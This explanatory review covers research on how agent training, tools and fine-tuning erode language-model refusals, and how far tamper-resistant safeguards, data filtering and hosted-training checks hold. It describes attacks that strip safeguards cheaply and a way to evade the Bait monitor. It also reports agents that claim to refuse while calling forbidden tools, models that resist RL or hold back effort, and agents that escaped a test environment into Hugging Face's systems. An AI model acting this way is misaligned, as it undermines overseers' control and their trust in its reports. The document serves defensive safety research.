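At each point in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers called its hidden state. Yang and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the start of harmful searches and at the start of harmless ones, and used the difference as a direction between harmful and harmless. Shifting the original models' states along this direction raised Qwen's search safety from 36.1 to 64.5 and Llama's from 27.6 to 54.5, which is good evidence that the direction affects what the models search for. After training, the models' states were about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end as before.

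A separate direction, which earlier research had linked to refusal, mainly changed how the models worded their refusals and did not change the content of their queries. This may explain how a model can keep refusing in words while its searches become less safe.

The researchers' remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward during training:

r = r_task − λ × max(0, h · d)

Here r_task is the reward for a correct answer, h is the hidden state at the start of a search, d is the harmful direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product h · d measures how far the state points in the harmful direction. A search on the harmless side has a negative product and receives no penalty. The training program reads h from a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training cannot lower the penalty by changing how it represents a search.

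The penalty returned search safety to the original level with little loss of accuracy and only 0.3% more computing. It needed no harmful examples, because about 10% of Qwen's ordinary queries and 14% of Llama's fell slightly on the harmful side. A penalty based on a random direction had no effect.

These results are encouraging, but the original level under the diagnostic condition was not high. Yang and colleagues tested the remedy only for search and only under that condition, not against someone trying to get around it. The penalty helps a developer who wants to keep a model safe, but anyone training a downloaded model for harmful purposes can leave it out.

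### Supervised training on web and coding tasks

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found larger and more visible changes. They trained their models on recorded examples of harmless web and coding tasks, using supervised fine-tuning rather than RL. The table shows how the models handled harmful tasks before and after this training.

| Model | Type of task | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
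|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | Web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Coding | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Coding | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Coding | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Coding | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Coding | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

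Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but weaker refusals are only part of the reason. On web tasks, Qwen refused more often after training and still completed four times as many harmful tasks. Before training, it had neither refused nor completed about 83% of the harmful web tasks, presumably because it was bad at using websites. Training taught it to use websites, and it applied that skill to harmful tasks too. Even for Llama, lost refusals cannot explain the whole change on web tasks, because the share of harmful tasks it completed rose by 38 percentage points and it had refused only 32% before training.

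The training had not erased the ability to refuse. When Hahm and colleagues made the trained Llama start every response with a short refusal phrase, it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success rate on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They therefore developed a method that automatically searches for opening words that increase refusals without hurting performance on harmless tasks as much. The method raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3% on the web and 44.6% in coding, and lowered performance on harmless tasks by 1.8%.

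### How much comes from the tools themselves

A model may have the same weights in a chat window and as an agent, but it receives different inputs. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of those inputs from the effect of training by comparing a model answering from memory, the same model with a search tool, and a version trained with RL to use the tool well. Adding the tool alone raised the rate of harmful answers to as much as twice the original. After RL that rewarded only correct answers, the rate was up to three times the original. Both figures are maximums and may come from different tests, so they don't show exactly how much each change contributed.

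This RL result is in some ways more worrying than Yang and colleagues', because the harmful answers appeared without a diagnostic condition. But when Zhan and colleagues mixed harmful requests into the training and rewarded safe queries and safe, useful answers, a 7-billion-parameter model gave more than 90% fewer harmful answers, with about the same accuracy on ordinary questions.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 multimodal models, which process images as well as text, without training them. Each model received harmful requests with accompanying pictures and responded both with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text from the image. Every model refused less often with the tools. The drop in refusal rate averaged 5.7 percentage points and ranged from 2.3 for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

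The tools' output seemed to matter little. When the researchers replaced the zoom tool with a fake that returned the original picture, the failure rate was almost the same (34.2%, against 34.0% with the real tool). They suggest that the harmful request has less influence on the model as tool results accumulate. Failures did become more common as the number of tool calls rose, but this is weak evidence, because a model can refuse without calling more tools. In a better test, the researchers showed the model the request and picture again just before its final answer. This lowered the failure rate by 7.6% on average, so the accumulation of tool results probably explains some of the effect but not most of it.

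The way a developer describes the tools to the model can matter much more. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1-8B the same harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent. It refused 58% of them as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. Pan and colleagues also measured how well an internal refusal signal distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.927 for the chatbot and 0.740 for the agent. Developers usually describe tools in a structured format meant for software, with labelled fields for each input. Rewriting these descriptions as plain text raised the agent's score to 0.885. Keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense barely helped, so the format seems to be the main problem.

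In their remedy, the model judges each request using the plain-text descriptions before it can act using the structured ones. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate from 23.8% to 70.6%. Because refusal rates can change this much without any training, a study of its effects has to test the model with the same tools and instructions before and after training. Otherwise, researchers may attribute an effect of the tools to the training.

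### Refusing in words and refusing in action

An agent can also write a refusal and carry out the request anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models in simulated workplaces with tools for accessing sensitive records. In some runs, a model called a forbidden tool and then told the user that it could not help. In adversarial runs where the models were instructed to check that each action was authorised, this still happened 219 times, or in roughly 5% of those runs.

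The wording of the instructions had a larger effect, changing the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal information, but the models attempted the calls just as often.

The mismatch was more common in smaller open-weight models. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven of these models harmful requests and the address of a relevant web page. Of the calls the models made to fetch the page, 33.6% came with a written refusal. Such a call is less serious than one that exports patient records, because reading a page changes nothing and the model can still decline to use what it reads. A model that makes no call isn't necessarily safe, though. Mistral-7B rarely fetched the page, but it gave harmful answers from memory in 64.5% of the cases where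 it made no call.

Whether a model refuses in text is only loosely related to whether it refuses to act. Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse in plain text. Three of these models could still use tools for harmless requests, and they also made fewer harmful tool calls, but none stopped making them altogether. Evaluators therefore need to check both what an agent writes and which tools it calls.

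### Where RL left refusals mostly intact

The main evidence that RL can preserve refusals comes from mathematics and coding tasks. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5 models trained with RL on problems whose answers a program could check. Across five sets of harmful requests, the average rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RL but rose by about 25 points after supervised fine-tuning.

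The average slightly understates the harm from RL, because three of the six RL-trained models started from versions without the usual assistant training and so had few refusals to lose. The other three all became somewhat more harmful on the largest test, which had 1,000 prompts. The harmfulness rate rose from 14.3% to 14.9% after training on code, from 14.3% to 17.1% after training on mathematics, and from 9.9% to 15.7% in a larger model trained on mathematics. Supervised training raised it more, to 27.5% and 50.3% in two models that started from the same larger model.

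Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. In an idealised form of RL, training multiplies the probability of each way of answering by exp(g/β), where g is its chance of success and β limits how far the model can change. If safe and unsafe ways of answering succeed equally often, they get the same multiplier, so the balance between them doesn't change. But if a model starts out answering unsafely 10% of the time, and unsafe answers succeed 90% of the time compared with 50% for safe ones, the unsafe share would rise to about 20% with β at 0.5.

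The proof treats each prompt separately, so it does not cover cases where training on one kind of request changes behavior on another. Yang and colleagues rewarded their models only on harmless questions, where an unsafe approach earned no extra reward, but the models' searches still became less safe.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, made a cleaner comparison by training the same models on the same tasks with both RL and supervised fine-tuning. On arithmetic puzzles, RL raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B by 60.4 percentage points and left its average score on other tests almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 25.5 points and lowered the average on the other tests by 36.4. The researchers attribute the difference to RL training the model on its own current answers, which requires smaller changes to the model than imitating someone else's.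 Supervised training on the model's recent answers also caused much less forgetting. Two of the other tests covered safety, but the average could stay almost unchanged even if the model refused less often.

Neither study gave its models tools, which may explain why their results look better than those for search. Practising search teaches a model to turn a user's request into a query and send it, which is also the first step in carrying out a harmful request, while practising mathematics teaches it little about how to respond to dangerous requests. The studies also used different measures from the search work. Cho and colleagues tested ordinary responses to harmful prompts, and Yang and colleagues' search models also looked unharmed on a similar test. RL on mathematics might also have hidden effects that would appear only when the model has tools.

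In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four models to act safely and then to be more helpful. About 84% of the safety gain survived. Plaut used a method that learns from pairs of better and worse attempts, not RL with checkable answers. "Safety" here mostly meant acting carefully, such as looking up a patient's records before changing a dose, which the models did poorly before the study's training. The result suggests that caution can last through later training, but it does not show that refusals would.

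### Giving agents an explicit way to refuse

MOSAIC, a training method from Microsoft Research, makes refusal one of the actions an agent can choose. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that plan a step, optionally write out a safety check, and then call either an ordinary tool or a special one that ends the task with a refusal. The researchers train the agents with RL, using another model to compare pairs of attempts at the same task and pick the safer and more appropriate one. Comparisons can still rank attempts that a simple pass-or-fail judge would label the same, so RL can learn from more groups of attempts.

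The results varied a lot between models:

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Harm score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 0.18 → 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 0.09 → 0.08 |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 0.02 → 0.03 |

Qwen2.5-7B improved the most, but this result is uncertain. In six further training runs, its refusal rate ranged from 75% to 94%, and the lowest is barely above the original model's 74%. The separate safety check seems to matter, because a version trained with the refusal tool but without the check refused only 59% of harmful tasks, fewer than the original model. Phi-4 had refused far too many harmless tasks, and training made it more useful but somewhat less safe.

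Some models refused far more often when simply given the option. As plain tool-using agents, GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks. With MOSAIC's instructions and refusal tool but no training, they refused more than 90% of them, and also began to refuse about a fifth of the harmless tasks.

Safety training can also make an agent much less useful. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper, supervised safety training cut Qwen3-4B's score on multi-step tool use from 64% to 17%, because the model had learned to avoid calling tools. With MOSAIC, by contrast, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a similar test rose from 21.0% to 28.5%.

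*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal training is the wrong approach for agents. Whether deleting a file is harmful depends on whether the user authorised it, and the text may not contain that information. The paper proposes giving an agent only the permissions it needs and enforcing them with software outside the model. This makes sense for a company running its own agents, but it does little to stop misuse of an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model also sets its permissions.

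### Why weaker refusals do not reveal dangerous skill

Most of these studies measure what a model is willing to do, not what it is able to do. Yang and colleagues' judge could rate a search query as harmful based on its wording alone, and writing such a query takes no expertise. A model that sends one may still be unable to understand the results or turn them into a workable plan.

Measures of willingness can give different results, because a model can comply with a worrying request but give a harmless answer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that as fine-tuning went on, a small Llama model complied with more requests, while the share of its answers rated harmful fell. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 as a plain agent refused none of the harmful tasks, yet its harm score was only 0.11.

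Completing more harmful tasks is closer to evidence of skill, but it does not show that a model had the skill before training. Hahm and colleagues' models learned to use websites and write code during the training, so much of the rise in harmful tasks completed probably came from this new general competence rather than from a dangerous ability that refusals had been hiding.

None of these studies compared the trained model with a helpful-only version of the original on a demanding test of the dangerous skill, with both models using the same tools. They therefore cannot show whether agent training recovered a suppressed capability.

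The danger from weaker refusals also depends on the subject. In gpt-oss, refusals had hidden a good deal of knowledge about biological threats but no skill at the hacking exercises.

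## Can safeguards be made to survive further training?

Developers can make a safeguard harder to remove, but nobody has built one that reliably survives further training by someone who holds the weights. The most durable method so far is to leave dangerous material out of pretraining, and even that helps only while the material is hard to obtain. Defences that train a model to resist fine-tuning have mostly failed when outsiders tested them, and few researchers have tested any defence against RL. A company that keeps the weights and sells training as a service has more options, because it can monitor the training and stop it.

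### Durability as a cost

Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so durability is best measured by how much data, computing and skill that takes. Researchers usually report how many fine-tuning steps (adjustments of the weights) a safeguard withstands, but this number can make it look stronger than it is. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the computers, code and expertise to run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of about 10,000 steps on a model with 7 billion parameters at roughly $50. At that rate, a safeguard that withstands 10,000 steps instead of 100 adds about $50 to an attacker's computing costs.

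Data can cost much more. To attack their own models, O'Brien and colleagues used a research collection of 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats, which had cost more than $200,000 to make, including its accompanying tests. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on comparable material and would need expert help. But if one attacker publishes the altered model, others can use it without paying for the data.

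For most safeguards, nobody can yet reliably estimate how much effort an attacker would need to remove them. Thinking Machines lists how the loss of safeguards depends on an attacker's effort among the open questions it would fund researchers to study.

Refusal training is easy to undo because it changes a model's outputs more than its knowledge. In the earlier French example, a few training samples may be enough to restore translation in the model that refuses every request, but the model that was never trained on French needs something like a dictionary.

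### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

One way to protect refusals is to rehearse the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in 2024. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain how it works. In each round of safety training, the developer simulates a short attack on the current model and measures how readily the attacked version gives harmful answers. The developer then adjusts the original model so that the next attack will achieve less. In simplified form, the training minimises

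L(θ) = average of H(attack(θ)) + λ × R(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. H is low if the attacked model still tends to refuse, R measures the damage to the model's ordinary abilities, and λ sets the balance between the two. Ordinary safety training lowers H(θ), the harmfulness of the current model, without accounting for how a few more training steps would change it.

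SEAM, a related defence, is designed to shape the weights so that adjustments that improve harmful answers also make harmless ones worse. An attacker would end up with a model that complies with harmful requests but is no longer much use.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, a 2024 critique of how researchers test such safeguards and a later comparison both found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and less capable. Small changes to the attack could defeat it, probably because TAR had trained the model against only certain attacks. Kuo and colleagues also got harmful answers from models protected by TAR and SEAM without any fine-tuning, because the models still contained the knowledge.

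In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared such defences by applying the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with added defences. They searched for the most damaging version of each attack. Another model scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness.

An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. When this limit was not applied, one model's accuracy on the test fell from 59% to 18%. That model looked very harmful by the first measure, but it had probably become too weak to be of much help to anyone.

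All 21 models could be made to score above 0.74 for harmfulness within that limit. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 compared with the same model undefended, but it also lowered the model's score on the knowledge test before any attack, from about 45% to about 18%. Of those 27 lost points, 8 came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Some of TAR's apparent safety may therefore come from the model being less capable, because the harmfulness score depends partly on how good the answer is.

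Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some did better against a much weaker attack that used few training steps and mostly harmless data. A defence called Booster, which simulates harmful updates and dampens their effect, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Such defences could help a company that fine-tunes a model on ordinary data and wants it to keep refusing harmful requests.

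Hossain and colleagues note that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while independent testers have found that the best withstand several hundred. Research on the approach continues. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) scales up the simulated attacks, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences erode as training continues.

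### How the defences fare against RL

None of TamperBench's nine attacks used RL, and most defences assume an attacker who trains on written examples. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these defences, including Booster and SEAM, against RL that rewarded harmful answers, using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last column shows school mathematics scores with the defence in place, before any attack.

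| Defence | Harmful answers before RL | Harmful answers after RL | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 78.6% | 89.4% |
| RepNoise | 1.9% | 75.4% | 77.0% |
| CTRAP | 0% | 68.7% | 60.2% |
| Booster | 0% | 57.2% | 69.0% |
| SEAM | 6.1% | 71.9% | 36.4% |
| TokenBuncher | 0% | 0.3% | 87.6% |

The four older defences failed within 50 steps of RL training. Feng and colleagues think this is because supervised training pulls a model towards fixed answers, so a defender can predict how the model will change and make those changes harder. The changes RL makes are harder to predict because they depend on what the model happens to try. RL also left the models' ordinary skills almost intact, while supervised training that removed refusals as thoroughly often damaged them.

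TokenBuncher, their own defence, exploits RL's need for variety. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a group of attempts that all get the same score teaches a model nothing. TokenBuncher therefore trains the model to answer harmful requests with nearly the same refusal every time. The measure of variety is entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over every possible next word, and p is each word's probability. Entropy is zero when one word is certain and high when many are about equally likely. Feng and colleagues prove that the size of an RL update is at most a constant times the square root of the model's average entropy. Cutting the entropy to a quarter would halve that limit.

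Low entropy alone gave limited protection, because some harmful requests still drew varied answers. TokenBuncher also adds random noise to the probabilities of words the model would almost never choose. If an attacker's training pushes the model away from refusing, that training also amplifies the noise, and the answers turn into nonsense.

Across the three models and four versions of RL, defended models gave harmful answers less than 2% of the time on both main tests, compared with 43% to 86% for undefended models. The defence also kept accuracy low on questions that combined hazardous knowledge with an openly harmful purpose. RL raised the undefended 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these questions from 15% to about 64%, while the defended version stayed at 8% or less.

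These numbers are impressive, but they come from the designers' own tests. Harmful answers rose to about 14% when the attack used requests unlike those in the defence's training. The tests covered written answers, not long tasks with tools. The designers also assumed an attacker who could afford fine-tuning but not large-scale post-training, whereas OpenAI assumed one with millions of dollars.

TokenBuncher also resembles the exploration hacking that Jang and colleagues studied, in which a model resists RL by never producing the behaviour that would earn a reward. Training on supervised examples quickly broke that resistance. Feng and colleagues expect attackers to try the same against TokenBuncher, so they combine it with SEAM. They report that the combination ruins the model's usefulness to the attacker, but it relies on SEAM, which has not held up well elsewhere.

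### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can instead try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion words and word fragments. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strict filter removed every flagged document, or 8% to 9% of the total. In the last stage of training, a milder version kept flagged documents that a classifier judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

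The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the removed subjects, they did no better than chance in the format that was harder to answer by elimination. They still resisted relearning those subjects after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as long as the post-training defences lasted.

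Those defences included circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it restored none of the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

Not every filter works this well. OpenAI's changes to gpt-oss's biology data seemed to make little difference. Casper and colleagues suggest that whether filtering works may depend on details that developers often leave out of their model cards.

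Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested the idea on protein language models. These learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, as ordinary language models learn from text. Scientists usually release them with open weights, and the most common safeguard is filtering the training data. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that either included or left out viral proteins, then compared the models' predictions about viral and other proteins.

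Filtering reduced the models' ability with viral proteins, especially in larger models, but barely affected their ability with non-viral ones. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. From the smallest model size to the largest, the unfiltered models' scores improved on both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models' scores improved 99% as much on non-viral proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones.

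Leaving sequences out of the pretraining data was also cheap to reverse. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance, and the most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79. It needed less than 0.5% as much data as the models had processed in pretraining. The cost rose three- to sixfold between the 650-million-parameter and 3-billion-parameter models, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. They trained each model only once, which makes the trend less certain.

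The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary of the study, concludes that filtering is "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". It adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they could release weights openly. The data-labelling company Scale and its research partners similarly report that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered biological models such as Evo 2, which learns from DNA, and that common techniques can recover it.

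The protein study and *Deep Ignorance* seem to conflict because they involve different kinds of data. The computing costs are about the same, at less than $100 in each case. Anyone can download most viral protein sequences from public databases, whereas assembling a good collection of text on biological threats takes experts and money. How well filtering protects a released model therefore depends mainly on how hard the missing data is to obtain. Maiwald and colleagues reach the same conclusion and suggest controlling access to the data as well as to the models.

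### Why filtering suits facts better than skills

As the earlier comparison of biology and hacking suggested, filtering works best on precise facts that appear in only a few documents. Models can learn skills and habits, including willingness to comply, from ordinary text throughout the training data. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text has not reliably made it harder to turn models toxic, and they suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance.

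Training on harmless text did not restore the missing facts in the *Deep Ignorance* models. But when Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered protein model to predict mutations in non-viral proteins only, its predictions for viral proteins also improved, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The unfiltered model gained even more from the same training, so the filter still had an effect, but the filtered model regained part of the skill from material the filter allowed.

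Hacking is closer to a skill, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit it without also harming defensive work.

The difference between facts and skills matters more under RL, which needs occasional successes to reinforce. A model will seldom guess a fact it lacks, but it may sometimes succeed at a task that requires a skill it has not mastered. Filtering might therefore hold up better against RL alone than against supervised training, which supplies the missing facts directly. This is only a prediction, because O'Brien and colleagues and Maiwald and colleagues both used supervised training rather than RL.

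A model with a browser can look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. When given the relevant abstract with each question, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no defence withstood fine-tuning when the model was also given the abstract.

The test probably overstates what a search tool would restore, since a real user's model has to find and recognise the right paper. But RL can teach a model to search better, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. Filtering protects least when the missing facts are online and the model searches well. It should work better for knowledge that specialists rarely write down.

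### What changes when a provider keeps the weights

All the defences discussed so far have to be built into the model's weights. Hossain and colleagues distinguish them from methods that work during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards, which are useful only to someone who controls the training. A provider of hosted fine-tuning has that control. Besides the screening, monitoring and withdrawal of access described earlier, it can test the finished model before allowing its use and filter its inputs and outputs.

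Inspecting the training data is not enough, because customers can write harmful examples that a moderation system won't flag. RL makes inspection even harder. In a hosted service for agentic RL, the customer supplies the tasks and scores the model's attempts on its own machines. The provider generates the attempts and updates the model without ever seeing the scoring rule.

In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) showed that a customer could abuse this arrangement. They used Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service, to reward the smaller gpt-oss model for harmful answers. Its harmfulness scores on three tests rose from about 5% or less to between 53% and 79%, and they put the cost of such an attack at as little as $20.

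Their defence, also called Bait, tests the customer's scorer. Before training starts, the provider prepares a separate model that gives openly harmful answers. During training, it mixes some of that model's answers with those of the customer's model and sends them all to be scored. It then calculates

δ = average score of the planted answers − average score of the others

A customer training a shopping assistant should give the planted answers low scores, so δ will be negative. If δ is zero or more, the provider assumes the customer is rewarding harm and reverses the scores, so training pushes the model away from whatever the customer rewarded. The update itself excludes the planted answers.

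This rule wrongly flagged as many as 75% of the harmless groups early on, when the model failed every task and all the scores were zero. These false alarms did little damage, because reversing a set of zeros changes nothing.

Huang and colleagues could not change how Tinker generates attempts, so they tested Bait on their own system, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The simulated attacker mixed harmful requests into three kinds of harmless work: a number game, household tasks in a text-based world, and online shopping. Bait lowered the average harmfulness score after training from 49.7% to 14.5%, with about the same accuracy on the harmless work. It added about 4% to the computing time and 47% to the memory needed. In the shopping test, though, the score was still 22%, give or take 14 points across three runs.

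An attacker who knows about Bait might try to spot the planted answers and mark them down. Huang and colleagues simulated an attacker who treated the highest-scoring answers as suspect. The provider then missed about 30% of the harmful groups, up from about 5%, but the model became no more harmful because the attacker had also marked down some of the model's own harmful answers, which undermined the training. The same tactic worked better when each group of 24 had only one planted answer, and the harmfulness score reached about 14% instead of 6%.

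The theory behind Bait shows where a better attacker could gain. The chance of missing a harmful group is at most

2 × exp(−n × d² / 2C²)

where n is the number of planted or ordinary answers, whichever is smaller, d is the expected gap between their average scores, and C is the highest possible score. An attacker who can recognise planted answers more accurately can shrink d without spoiling the training. The guarantee is also loose. With six planted answers in 24 and the largest possible gap, it promises only that the provider will miss no more than about 10% of harmful groups. Huang and colleagues tried a single adaptive strategy, so Bait's resistance to a determined customer remains uncertain.

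Bait also checks for only one kind of abuse, a scorer that prefers openly harmful answers. A program that rewards a model for solving security exercises would not reward such answers, so Bait would not flag it even if the training made the model a better hacker. Bait would probably also miss training on harmless web searches that weakens a model's safety by accident. To catch either, the provider would have to test the finished model's skills and refusals, as a careful developer does before a release. If the tests missed something, the provider could still withdraw the model, which the developer could not do after a release.

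## How do evaluators estimate a ceiling, and how far can it be trusted?

The best score a model gets on a test is a lower bound on its ability, because someone else might be able to get a higher score from it. To estimate a ceiling from that score, evaluators have to assume how much money, skill, data and time an attacker has. OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss is fairly convincing for the attacker OpenAI described, but outsiders could check only part of it. Estimating a ceiling is also risky, because evaluators have to run a model with its safeguards reduced. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models.

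### From a lower bound to a ceiling

Call everything that somebody does to get a result from a model a method, including the training, prompts, tools and number of attempts. If S(m) is the score a model reaches with method m, the ceiling for an attacker with resources R is

C(R) = the highest S(m) among all the methods that R can pay for

A tester can try only a few methods, so the best result is at or below C(R), the ceiling for somebody with the same resources, and nobody knows how far below. Adding resources can raise C(R) but never lower it, since an attacker with more resources can do anything that one with fewer can.

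A tester with far more resources than an attacker may reach a higher score than the attacker could, even without finding the best method. Wallace and colleagues used this reasoning for gpt-oss. They argued that some of their data took expertise to assemble, which helped them estimate an upper bound on what a novice could gain.

The argument is strong for training methods, where few attackers could match OpenAI. It is weaker for data, because a state weapons programme might hold material that OpenAI lacks. It is weakest for time, because OpenAI considered only outside suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, while someone who downloads the weights can keep trying for years and use methods invented after the release.

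OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker also exclude some dangers. In its review of the gpt-oss tests, METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. The assumptions did not cover this case, although it could give a more capable model to people who could never have trained one.

A ceiling is more believable when different methods agree on it. For hacking, OpenAI tried RL, supervised fine-tuning and having the model choose among several options, and none improved gpt-oss much. But all three used the same basic tools, and the two kinds of training shared many exercises, so a single weakness could have limited all three. Supervised fine-tuning is still a useful check on RL, because a model can keep its score down by deliberately avoiding success during RL.

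### What can make a score too high

A model that has practised on the test questions, or finds the answers online, will score above its real ability, so its score is not a lower bound on that ability. OpenAI guarded against this by using held-out hacking challenges and blocking websites. It also dropped a few Cybench challenges that overlapped with its other sets, and reran o3 on ProtocolQA with the same kind of block to make the comparison fair.

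These precautions can also make a score underestimate what a real attacker could do. An attacker can open any web page, and may be able to practise on something very similar to the target. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who studies a system in advance and builds a copy to train on. In their experiment, a model solved some of 54 practice challenges, and they fine-tuned it on its 33 successful attempts. It then did better on 36 other challenges from the same competition. Held-out tasks and blocked pages give a cleaner measure of general skill, but an attacker with one known target may not need it.

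Sometimes the test itself is faulty. An earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated models' performance, according to METR, and OpenAI had to fix it and retest every model.

More subtly, choosing the best of many results inflates the estimate. Suppose ten methods would all score 50% in the long run, and chance typically moves each measured score by about three points. The highest of the ten will average about 54.6%, even though no method is better than the others. Rerunning the winning method on fresh tasks would correct this. For a safety estimate, at least, overstating capability errs on the side of caution.

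### What can make a score too low

Evaluators differ widely in how many attempts they give a model. Wei and colleagues found that OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at each hacking task when it tested o3, Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the British and American government institutes allowed 10 for OpenAI's o1. They recommend that evaluators keep raising both the number of attempts and the number of steps in each attempt until the score levels off, and publish evidence that it has.

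That would be a real improvement, but a score can level off well below the ceiling. In the invented tests described earlier, where a model succeeds often on half the tasks and very rarely on the rest, the score would stay near 50% for dozens of attempts and then start to climb again. More steps do not always help either, since Wei and colleagues' agents often got stuck repeating the same command.

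Better tools can matter more than extra attempts, as Japan's AI Safety Institute found when it corrected the software settings for GLM-5.3. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they might have got better results from gpt-oss by giving it specialised security software, combining it with other models, or having another model pick the best of several answers. They used none of these methods widely.

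Refusals can also lower a score, so METR asked OpenAI to count them separately from failed attempts. OpenAI responded by publishing results for gpt-oss with compliance training alone. Those results let people outside the company see how much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals.

Reviewers also proposed testing how an attacker might combine models, using a strong closed model for the steps it will help with and a weaker open-weight model for the steps it refuses. OpenAI would count the closed model's refusals as zeros, then fill them in with another model's answers. OpenAI declined because closed models already answered nearly all of its test questions, which are mostly harmless in themselves. That is a fair reason not to run the calculation on those tests, but it doesn't establish how much gpt-oss would add for an attacker whose requests are openly dangerous. A ceiling for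 one model used alone does not cover that case.

Test scores do not measure every useful quality of a model. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to run or fine-tune, and how often it makes things up. For example, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker might prefer it to a slightly stronger model that needs a rack of machines.

### Expert baselines and error bars

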